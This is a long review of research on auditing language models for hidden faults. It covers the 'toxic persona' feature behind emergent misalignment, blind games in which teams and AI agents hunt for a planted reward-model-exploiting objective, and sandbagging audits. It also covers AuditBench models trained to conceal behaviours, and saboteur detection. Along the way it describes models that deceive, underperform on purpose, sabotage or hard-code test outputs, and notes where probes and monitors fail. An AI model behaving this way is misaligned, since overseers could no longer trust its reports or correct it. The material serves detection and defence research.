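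To find out which of these features mattered, Wang and colleagues added each one's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether the model began to misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect usually responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, that playing a bad one is an easy way to fit the bad advice it is fine-tuned on, and that this character then appears in other conversations too.

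The change in this one feature perfectly separated the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had selected the feature using nine of the misaligned models, along with prompts already known to bring out the misbehaviour. However, they report that comparing GPT-4o with one misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features. A developer who had seen one failure could therefore have used the feature to check later models for the same problem.

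The best evidence of early warning comes from models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But these were separate models trained on different mixtures, not successive stages of one model's training. Nobody showed that the 5% models went on to misbehave, so the increased activity at that level is more a sign of bad training data than a correct prediction of the model's behaviour.

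The closest thing to a test on a new kind of failure came from a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. It also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before training. In other tests, this model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The researchers also compared the features' activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcastic characters were still among the 100 that had increased most. Someone reading through that list might have become suspicious without knowing what the model would do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew about the misbehaviour and could readily reproduce it.

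### Replications and failures to transfer

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models. They compared models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusal and safety became less active. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

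The replication also makes the method look harder to use. Most of the 200 features that changed the most had no apparent connection to alignment. The researchers picked roughly 30 features per model by hand, and only about 20% of these caused misalignment when strengthened. Human judgement did help, since features chosen at random from the same list almost never caused it. How much a feature had increased did not predict how strongly it could cause misbehaviour.

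Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Screening out every text that activates the features would therefore remove a lot of harmless fiction.

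Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a direction taken from one misaligned model can be misleading in another. They trained two copies of an Olmo model, one on bad medical advice and one on insecure code. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Directions from datasets in a similar chat or advice format were much more alike.

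Monitors may also need to track more than one kind of feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that can restore good behaviour when strengthened but have little power to cause bad behaviour. A monitor that tracks only increases in a toxic persona feature would not detect a weakening of these features.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers the objection that researchers find such features only after a failure. Its researchers extracted persona directions before any misaligned model existed. Removing these directions during training prevented the broad misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions did not. But as in most tests of concept ablation fine-tuning, they already knew which fault they wanted to prevent.

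### Which questions will get bad answers

Even after harmful training, a model answers many questions normally. Li and colleagues tried to predict which ones would go wrong. They ran the original model on the training prompts and on 822 ordinary user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. For each user prompt, they measured the distance between its activation and the average activation on the training prompts:

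distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The prediction was that prompts close to the training data would receive the most harmful answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07, so the prompts close to the data weren't simply ones that the models already handled badly.

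The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual prompts are. It uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers also showed the pattern. In the three advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended. "What should I do about my job?" leaves more room for harmful advice than "Translate this sentence", and someone could guess that without examining activations. Open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code.

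Distance helps predict where a change in behaviour will spread, but not whether the change will be harmful. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets contain the same 6,000 requests, so both would give the same distances, although only the insecure one causes misalignment. Distance also failed on a finer test, where the researchers added random word fragments to the end of a question. This often changed how harmful the answers were, but the correlation with distance was no stronger than −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own harmfulness scores predicted harmfulness much better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75. However, the researchers could fit it only after training the harmful model and grading its answers.

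Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. Their predictor needed the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions to predict its scores on others, so it could extend an incomplete behavioural test but not replace one.

### Forecasts without a named trait

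Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, come closest to forecasting changes that nobody has named. They studied preference data, which pairs a chosen response with a rejected one for each prompt. Training on these pairs makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. The researchers ran both responses through a model with an SAE, grouped features that tend to be active together, and looked for groups that were more active on either the chosen or the rejected responses.

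For a single feature, a pair scores +1 if the feature is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The forecast compares the average score on one topic with the average everywhere else:

predicted change = average score within the topic − average score outside it

Suppose that in 100 pairs about dangerous requests, a refusal feature is active only in the chosen response 10 times and only in the rejected response 40 times. The average difference between chosen and rejected responses is (10 − 40)/100 = −0.3. If the average on other topics is 0.1, the predicted change is −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, so training on these pairs should make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

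Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed in the model's responses. A second version, which predicted changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. The predictions and outcomes were both measured in features, on prompts from the same dataset, so these results don't by themselves show that a person could have foreseen a change in behaviour.

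The forecast about refusals is better evidence. The features showed that Dolci contained many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. Standard safety tests then confirmed that training on Dolci made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the same happened in three other models with up to 70 billion parameters. The prompt-specific version also pointed to flattery in answers about speculative physics and made-up links in answers about sensitive subjects, and both increased after training. Bhalla and colleagues chose these examples because they were striking, so the examples don't show how often such a description is wrong.

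The researchers could not always prevent a problem they knew about. They restored refusals by lowering the training reward for responses in which the unwanted features were active. For four prompt-specific behaviours, their best methods reduced the problem on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable. They suspect the other behaviours are too closely tied to what the model learns from the rest of the data.

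A language model might be able to make the same forecasts just by reading the dataset. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for a judge model that predicts how a model trained on the data will behave, even on unrelated prompts. The judge doesn't need activations or a list of traits, so it is the natural alternative to compare with Bhalla and colleagues' method. Rare patterns would be a hard test for the judge, because some of the prompt groups identified with SAE features made up only about 0.1% of Dolci, and a judge that reads a sample of the data could easily miss them.

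## Blind audits by human teams

Bhalla and colleagues could check a forecast by training a model and measuring what changed. An auditor who examines a finished model usually has no such check, so they can't tell whether they have missed a fault. Researchers who plant a fault in a model know the right answer and can see whether other people find it.

In a blind audit, a red team trains a fault into a model and keeps it secret. A blue team investigates the model for a limited time and submits its conclusions, and the red team or a referee grades them against the actual fault. Because the blue team submits its conclusions before learning what the fault is, it can't fit an explanation to a known failure. The red team can also give several blue teams different kinds of access to test whether looking inside the model helps.

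Early blind audits used image classifiers. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans, rules that make a network give a wrong answer when an image contains a certain trigger. One trojan made the network label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Nine tools generated images of possible triggers, and 1,000 people used these images to pick the real trigger from eight options. With images from any single tool, people were right at most 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry beat the earlier record of 49% and that two of the five entries identified all four additional secret triggers. Both compared the faulty network with a clean one, which a developer looking for an unplanned fault may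 not have. Triggers that changed the style of a whole image, such as a wood-grain texture, remained very hard to find.

### One hidden objective, 52 symptoms

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) applied the design to a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Samuel Marks had also led the work on SHIFT.

The planted fault involves reward models. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that predicts how human raters would score the chatbot's answers. If the reward model has a flaw, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws. According to three of these, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, German answers that ask the user for a tip, and health advice that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor.

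The red team generated about 520,000 documents that presented these invented flaws as the findings of an invented Oxford study, then trained the model on those documents. The team next trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws but gave it no such training on the other five. It also trained the model not to reveal why it behaved this way.

The five held-out flaws show whether the model had learned 47 separate habits or a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly like. Separate habits would give it no reason to exploit the other five. The researchers measured

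exploitation rate = answers that exploit the flaw / answers in which the model could have exploited it

| Stage of training | 47 trained flaws | 5 held-out flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After training on example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because some of these behaviours are normal. Some recipes should contain chocolate.

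When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, the rate for the held-out flaws rose only from 17% to 20%. The larger rise therefore depended mostly on what the model had learned from the documents. A few example answers had shown held-out flaws by mistake, but the rate also rose when the researchers skipped the example answers in training. The final model also tended to exploit new flaws described in a news article in the prompt.

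### What the teams had to predict

Four teams first searched the model for any concerning behaviour. The organisers then described one of the five held-out flaws, the model's habit of ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. The teams had to explain this quirk and list other behaviours with the same cause, gaining a point for each correct behaviour and losing one for each wrong one. To pass, a team had to attribute the quirk to reward-model flaws and identify at least 47 of the 52 flaws (more than 90%).

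This makes part of the exercise a prediction of unseen failures. A team that had noticed chocolate in a sushi recipe still had to infer that the model asks German speakers for tips. This was easier once a team knew about the invented study, because it could copy the list of flaws from the documents or get it from the model, which could list all 52 when asked about the study by name. The hard part was discovering that the study existed. The teams also didn't have to predict how often each behaviour would occur.

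Three of the four teams passed. The table gives the time each took to discover that the model knew about the flaws.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internals and training data | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Internals and training data | SAE features and partly written answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Internals and training data, but no SAEs | Partly written answers and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
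| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

About 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the training data, or one in 10,000, came from the invented documents. All three successful teams found some of these sequences.

Team 3 never used the model's internals. It wrote the beginning of an answer as if the model were making private notes, then let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these words when it found the documents by chance, while searching for an invented person's name from another part of the data. The model that wrote the documents had used the same name.

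Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to show each quirk.

The comparison between teams 3 and 4 suggests that training data mattered more than access to the model's internals. It can't show whether internals alone would have been enough, because no team had access to them without also having the data.

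### Ninety minutes with an SAE

Team 1 solved the problem when only one of its researchers had started work. The game's instructions mentioned concerning behaviours, so this researcher gave the model sentences about such behaviours and checked which SAE features activated. The second of these sentences was "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors."

Starting from a vague suspicion, the researcher checked almost 200 of the features active at the sentence's final full stop and found one that was most active on training text about reward-model flaws. This text, a tiny fraction of the training data, came from the invented documents.

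Ninety minutes is probably not a typical time. The team could train its SAEs before the game began. The organisers had also planned for a single team with SAEs, but the researcher, who was in New York, found the answer before most colleagues in California were awake. The organisers then split the group in two so that those who hadn't seen the solution could continue, so Team 1's time is that of the fastest person in a larger group. Before the game, another researcher with the same kind of access had spent nine hours on a prototype of the model without finding its objective.

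Marks and colleagues later checked whether the SAE had been necessary. They tried semantic search, which uses a small separate model to convert every training document and a query into vectors, then ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. When they used the researcher's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Reading 20 documents is less work than interpreting almost 200 features, and the search doesn't use the audited model. Even a keyword search for "concerning behavior", a phrase close to the wording of the instructions, would have worked, since about one in 27 results was an invented document.

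This check weakens the team's result as evidence for interpretability. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that misbehave, so the feature may have responded only to that topic. The researchers had first thought that the SAE had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. Search would also have worked for team 2, which found its key feature by giving the model a list of the strange behaviours it had noticed. A search with the same list returns an invented document as the first result.

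### The omelette that search could not explain

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a plain-language account of the same study, gives a counterexample to the idea that SAEs are just doing "fancy semantic search". Suppose an auditor notices that the model has put chocolate in an omelette. A search for similar training documents finds other recipes, which don't explain the chocolate. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model flaws as well as some for cooking.

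Marks and colleagues tested this on six behaviours. They ranked a million features by their total activity over a conversation and also by their effect on the model's answer:

effect = log(probability of the answer with the feature strengthened) − log(probability with it weakened)

If an answer has a probability of 0.4 with a feature strengthened and 0.1 with it weakened, the effect is log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39. A negative effect means that strengthening the feature makes the answer less likely. The table shows the position of the highest-ranked feature for reward-model flaws, and its last column ignores the sign of the effect.

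| Behaviour | Trained or held out | Rank by activity | Rank by size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate in an omelette | Trained | 18 | 5 |
| Atomic numbers of elements | Trained | 18 | 63 |
| Exclamation marks in Portuguese | Trained | 40 | 16 |
| Compliments in Chinese | Held out | 27 | 3 |
| Extra verse about a poem | Held out | 51 | 8 |
| Colour words in Spanish | Held out | 62 | 30 |

An auditor who noticed any one of these quirks could have found a relevant feature by reading the 62 most active. An omelette recipe has no obvious similarity to a report on reward models, so a shared topic is a poor explanation. The held-out behaviours are especially interesting because the later stages of training did not teach them directly. For these behaviours, the features seem to show a connection between behaviour and cause that searching the data did not reveal.

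However, the researchers already knew which feature they were looking for. They used an SAE trained after the game, which had better features for these flaws than the teams had, and they chose the intervention strength after seeing results. A blind auditor would have to notice the right feature among dozens of others, some of which might look equally suspicious. Nobody measured how often an auditor would find suspicious features in the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no planted objective.

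The evidence that these features cause the behaviour is also mixed. In the chocolate example, strengthening the feature made the answer more likely, as expected. But for the Chinese compliments and the Portuguese exclamation marks, strengthening the features with the largest effects seems to have made the behaviour less likely. Marks and colleagues found such reversals for several flaws and could not explain them. A feature can help identify the right explanation even if strengthening it doesn't produce the behaviour, as with the sign-matching heads in the bracket models.

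In 100 ordinary conversations, two of the features for reward-model flaws were active on 91% and 96% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. If they are active in nearly every conversation, their activity during a chocolate recipe may also be weak evidence about what the model will do with omelettes. But their frequent activity could help an auditor who hasn't noticed any quirk. Only 83 features were active on more than 90% of these markers, so an auditor could read them all and find two about reward-model flaws. The researchers thought of this method only after seeing one of the features there, so it still needs a blind test.

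The blind teams didn't need SAEs to solve this problem, since search also worked. The omelette example is better evidence that features can reveal something search can't, but only people who already knew the answer have shown this. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help with audits in principle, and that they would need more blind experiments to know whether it does in practice.

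### Telling honest models from underperforming ones

Every team in that game had a faulty model, so the game did not test whether auditors would mistake a sound model for a faulty one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which might lead a developer to underestimate its abilities. The auditors, called the blue team, received five models without being told that two sandbagged and three did not. They had the models' weights but no information about how the red team had trained them.

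In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and applying probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. It accused all three honest models, and the only model it judged fit for use was Cedar, which underperformed on many tests.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. This time it caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, which raised its score to two out of five, but it no longer accused Oak. Declaring all five models honest would have scored three but found no sandbagging.

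The table summarises how the main methods did. It includes some results from after the game, when the researchers knew the answers.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers | Not detected | Some suspicion | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying other prompts | Not detected | Some suspicion | Frequent false alarms |
| Probes for deception | Detected | Not detected | Some false alarms |
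| Training on one correct answer | Detected | Detected only after the game | Some false alarms |

The probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. The blue team had trained them on each model's activations as it made true and false statements while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. Later analysis confirmed that they were higher when Cedar underperformed than when it worked at full ability. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and cleared Cedar.

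The team had some reason for caution. Harmless habits of style set off the probes in one honest model and in Oak. Another honest model looked suspicious when the team compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when it used a larger and more varied set. Oak's scores were no higher when it underperformed than when it didn't. The team's checks correctly indicated that it should ignore Oak's probe, but the team had no equally convincing way to confirm that Cedar's was working.

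Training was the most effective method, although it doesn't involve interpreting any features. The blue team trained each model repeatedly on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on that test improved. Cedar improved greatly wherever it had been underperforming. The team ran out of time to try training Oak on the hacking exercises, which would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a science test, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, because the training removed the underperformance in both models.

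Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game. In both underperforming models, features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active during the tests. But the red team had made both from an ordinary Llama model, and in that model the most active feature on the tests was one for refusing unethical requests, even though the model didn't refuse anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

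In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two underperforming models by reading answers, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three honest ones. The red team had made only a token effort to mislead it. Reading answers failed when the red team made a real effort to defeat it, so the result depends on how hard the red team tries.

### How much four teams and one model can show

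The reward-model game shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it allows only a rough estimate of how often audits would succeed. All three teams with training data succeeded. If each such team had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed in about one game in 20. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the teams as independent, and two of them began as one team with shared preparation. The speed of the fastest team is even weaker evidence about SAEs, since the teams differed in size, experience and luck.

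The sandbagging game comes closer to testing internals without training data, since the blue team had full access to the models' weights but not to the data that produced the fault. The blue team's poor results suggest that access to internals is not enough by itself. But this was one team, looking for a different kind of fault, and it did not use SAEs during the game, so we can't infer how Marks and colleagues' teams would have done without the documents.

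Those documents are the main reason to doubt that the reward-model game resembles a real audit, because they stated the cause of the model's behaviour in plain language. Teams could search for them. They probably made it easier for an SAE to learn a feature for the flaws, and they supplied the example texts that let a person understand that feature. The model could describe the flaws because it had been trained on descriptions of them. In a reply to a comment on Anthropic's account, one of the researchers agreed that this was plausibly quite important for all of the auditing methods.

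An unplanned fault may leave no such explanation in the data. For example, Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset contained nothing about giving harmful advice to bored users, so a search through it would have found only programming tasks. The toxic persona feature shows that an SAE can be informative even when the fine-tuning data doesn't describe the fault, although the researchers who found the feature were not working blind.

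A planted fault may be harder or easier to find than a natural one. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its objective secret, which may have made the audit unrealistically hard in that respect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that underperforms strategically, rather than because it was trained to, might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas their models could underperform without such reasoning. Their models may also have had no internal representation of underperforming on purpose, which would make them harder for a probe to detect. But a model that sandbags strategically might resist the training that worked so well on Cedar and Oak. Casper and colleagues thought planted faults might be much easier to find in image classifiers, because networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly.

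A harder version of the reward-model game would withhold the documents and include some models with no planted objective. It could also test prediction more directly by showing teams some of the quirks and asking them to use the model's features to forecast others, and how often each would occur, before anyone ran the model on the relevant prompts. A control group could make the same forecasts from the known quirks without seeing the features. Such a game is hard to repeat with people, because auditors who have learned the answer can't audit the same model blind again, whereas researchers can start an AI agent afresh for every audit.

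## Blind audits by AI agents across many models

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers had an AI agent play the reward-model game that their human teams had played. People can't repeat such a game. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that there are too few skilled auditors for reliable statistics. But researchers can run an agent many times, both with and without a tool, and compare the success rates.

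The first agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine SAE features. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, success rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a model it had not been tuned for. A second agent wrote tests for behaviours someone had already named, and in 88% of runs its test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. A third held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts.

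### Fifty-six models with known faults

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from a handful of models to 56, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice, but others appear only in certain conversations. For example, some models favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others uncritically praise anyone who claims to be an Anthropic researcher.

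The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI model whose evaluators had observed the behaviour. During the audits, each model received an instruction identifying it as PRISM-4.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using one of two methods. The milder was ordinary fine-tuning on answers with the admissions edited out. The stronger, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

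The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's instructions. In 12 of the 13 tool configurations, it also had one other tool. It audited every model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the agent had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess correctly described the planted behaviour.

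Allowing ten guesses raises the score considerably. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Guesses in a real audit aren't independent, but a 40% success rate still doesn't mean that the agent's best guess is right 40% of the time. Agents aren't penalised for wrong guesses here, whereas the human teams lost a point for each wrong behaviour they listed. This scoring rule is the same for every tool, so it matters less for comparing tools than for judging how far a developer could trust an agent's report.

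As in the reward-model game, the test included no sound models, so it couldn't measure how often the auditor would accuse one by mistake. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, which made them easier to catch than the AuditBench models.

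### The best tools did not look inside

The table gives success rates across all 56 models for the tools whose overall results Sheshadri and colleagues discuss. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, so the agent doesn't have to write them itself.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the audited model does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers the agent's messages | 35.5% |
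| Scaffolded text completion | Continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Continues many answers that the second model has begun | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Responds to prompts that the agent writes itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri, an automated tester | Takes part in test conversations, which the agent reads as summaries | 30.9% |
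| Honesty steering (white-box) | Answers while the tool pushes its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools were SAE features, activation oracles (which describe activations in words), the logit lens (which converts activations in a middle layer into likely next words), and a second kind of steering. On average, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with the milder training against admissions. Success stayed at about 34% on the demonstration-trained models with the same milder training. After KTO training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and by 3.8 points on demonstration-trained ones, the hardest group.

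The black-box tools' lead also depends on how the researchers planted the fault. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the milder training and 82.6% after KTO. Its success rate across all four equally sized groups was 58.0%, so it averaged only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 reports about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when asked to continue plain text. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

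These figures come from a second round of experiments. In the first version of the study, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for ordinary chat. They later found that some KTO-trained models sometimes continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. They discovered this unplanned fault by having a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts, without examining any activations. An error in the training data had caused it, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

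### One success for SAE features

SAE features gave little benefit on any of the four groups, but they helped with one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in eight with the SAE tool. The tool returned features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared.

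An improvement this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons, though with 56 models there were many comparisons to pick an example from. The content of the features makes chance a less likely explanation. A bigger concern is that this was one of the 12 models the researchers used to tune the tools, including the filter that selected which SAE features the agent saw. All 12 had received the milder training against admissions, so tuning may also explain part of the white-box tools' advantage on the easiest targets.

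The discovery also did not require SAE features. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of the 16 audits, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each did so in 15.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the demonstration-trained version. When the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

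The design of the SAE tool may explain why it missed this. The agent saw only the features active on 50 fixed, general prompts and could not choose its own. If none of the prompts mentioned Anthropic, features linked to the behaviour might never have activated. The tool also ranked features by strength, without comparing them with the original Llama model, so ordinary features could crowd out those that training had changed. The SAE had been made for the original model, so it might have lacked a feature for something the audited model learned later.

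### Evidence that the agent could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's output would help an auditor find it. Some tools produced useful evidence by this standard but did not improve the agent's results, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The clearest example is a model that cheats on impossible programming problems. Suppose a problem comes with two tests, one expecting 7 for the input 2 and the other expecting 12 for the input 5. The model writes a program that returns 7 for 2 and 12 for 5, then presents it as a general solution. The SAE tool found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code. To expose the fault, they needed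 to give the model an impossible problem with visible tests and check whether its program worked on other inputs.

Agents had similar trouble with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model described its planted behaviour, enthusiasm that grew as the conversation went on, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, which led agents to follow false leads. On the easiest targets, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

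Black-box tools improved greatly with scaffolding, in which a second model writes the prompts. White-box tools might improve with similar design work, and a more capable agent might use them better. But part of the gap comes from hindsight. A judge who knows that a model fakes solutions can immediately see why a feature for programming contests matters, while an auditor who doesn't know this has to pick the feature out of a long list and guess which of many possible faults it indicates.

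*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows that hidden objectives are much easier to find with the right comparison. The researchers planted hidden objectives in two models, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then trained SAEs on the part of the activations that features from a set of reference models couldn't explain. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six reported runs. But the ranking compared text that showed the objective with text that didn't, so someone had to know the objective to produce the ranking.

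### Traces left by narrow training

Planting a fault may also leave signs inside a model that a natural fault would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

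δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before it)

They then converted δ into likely words and added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For the financial model, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web text had nothing to do with finance. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model with δ added wrote about tripling risk to increase returns.

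With this information, an agent based on GPT-5 did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training as when it could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details. This is one of the largest advantages for a white-box method in any blind audit, and the agent needed no training data.

One of the 33 models had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, so searching the data would not have revealed the preference. The word list for δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference.

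However, Minder and colleagues suspect that most of these traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a subject, the model can shift its activations towards that subject even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though sometimes the model also learned the intended lesson less well. A developer's main training run covers many subjects, so a fault it accidentally introduces may not leave such a clear trace. Results from narrowly trained models may therefore overstate how well white-box methods would work in a real audit.

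A developer can also compare two versions of a model using only their answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from both versions to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped and summarised them. In the other, the researchers ran the same answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that were more active on one version's text. Neither method examined the activations of the two versions being compared.

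Both methods revealed that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. On new prompts, this description applied to only 3.4% of answer pairs, but it identified the right model every time it applied. The two methods performed about equally well overall, and the language model's descriptions were broader and easier to use. For example, the language model described one version as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method showed more vertical bars and hyphens.

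Both methods missed a model that assumed its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model did not state this assumption in any of its answers, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have helped.

### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles offer a way to test that suggestion. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a language model to answer questions about activations. The oracle receives a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" along with placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the audited model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

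h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

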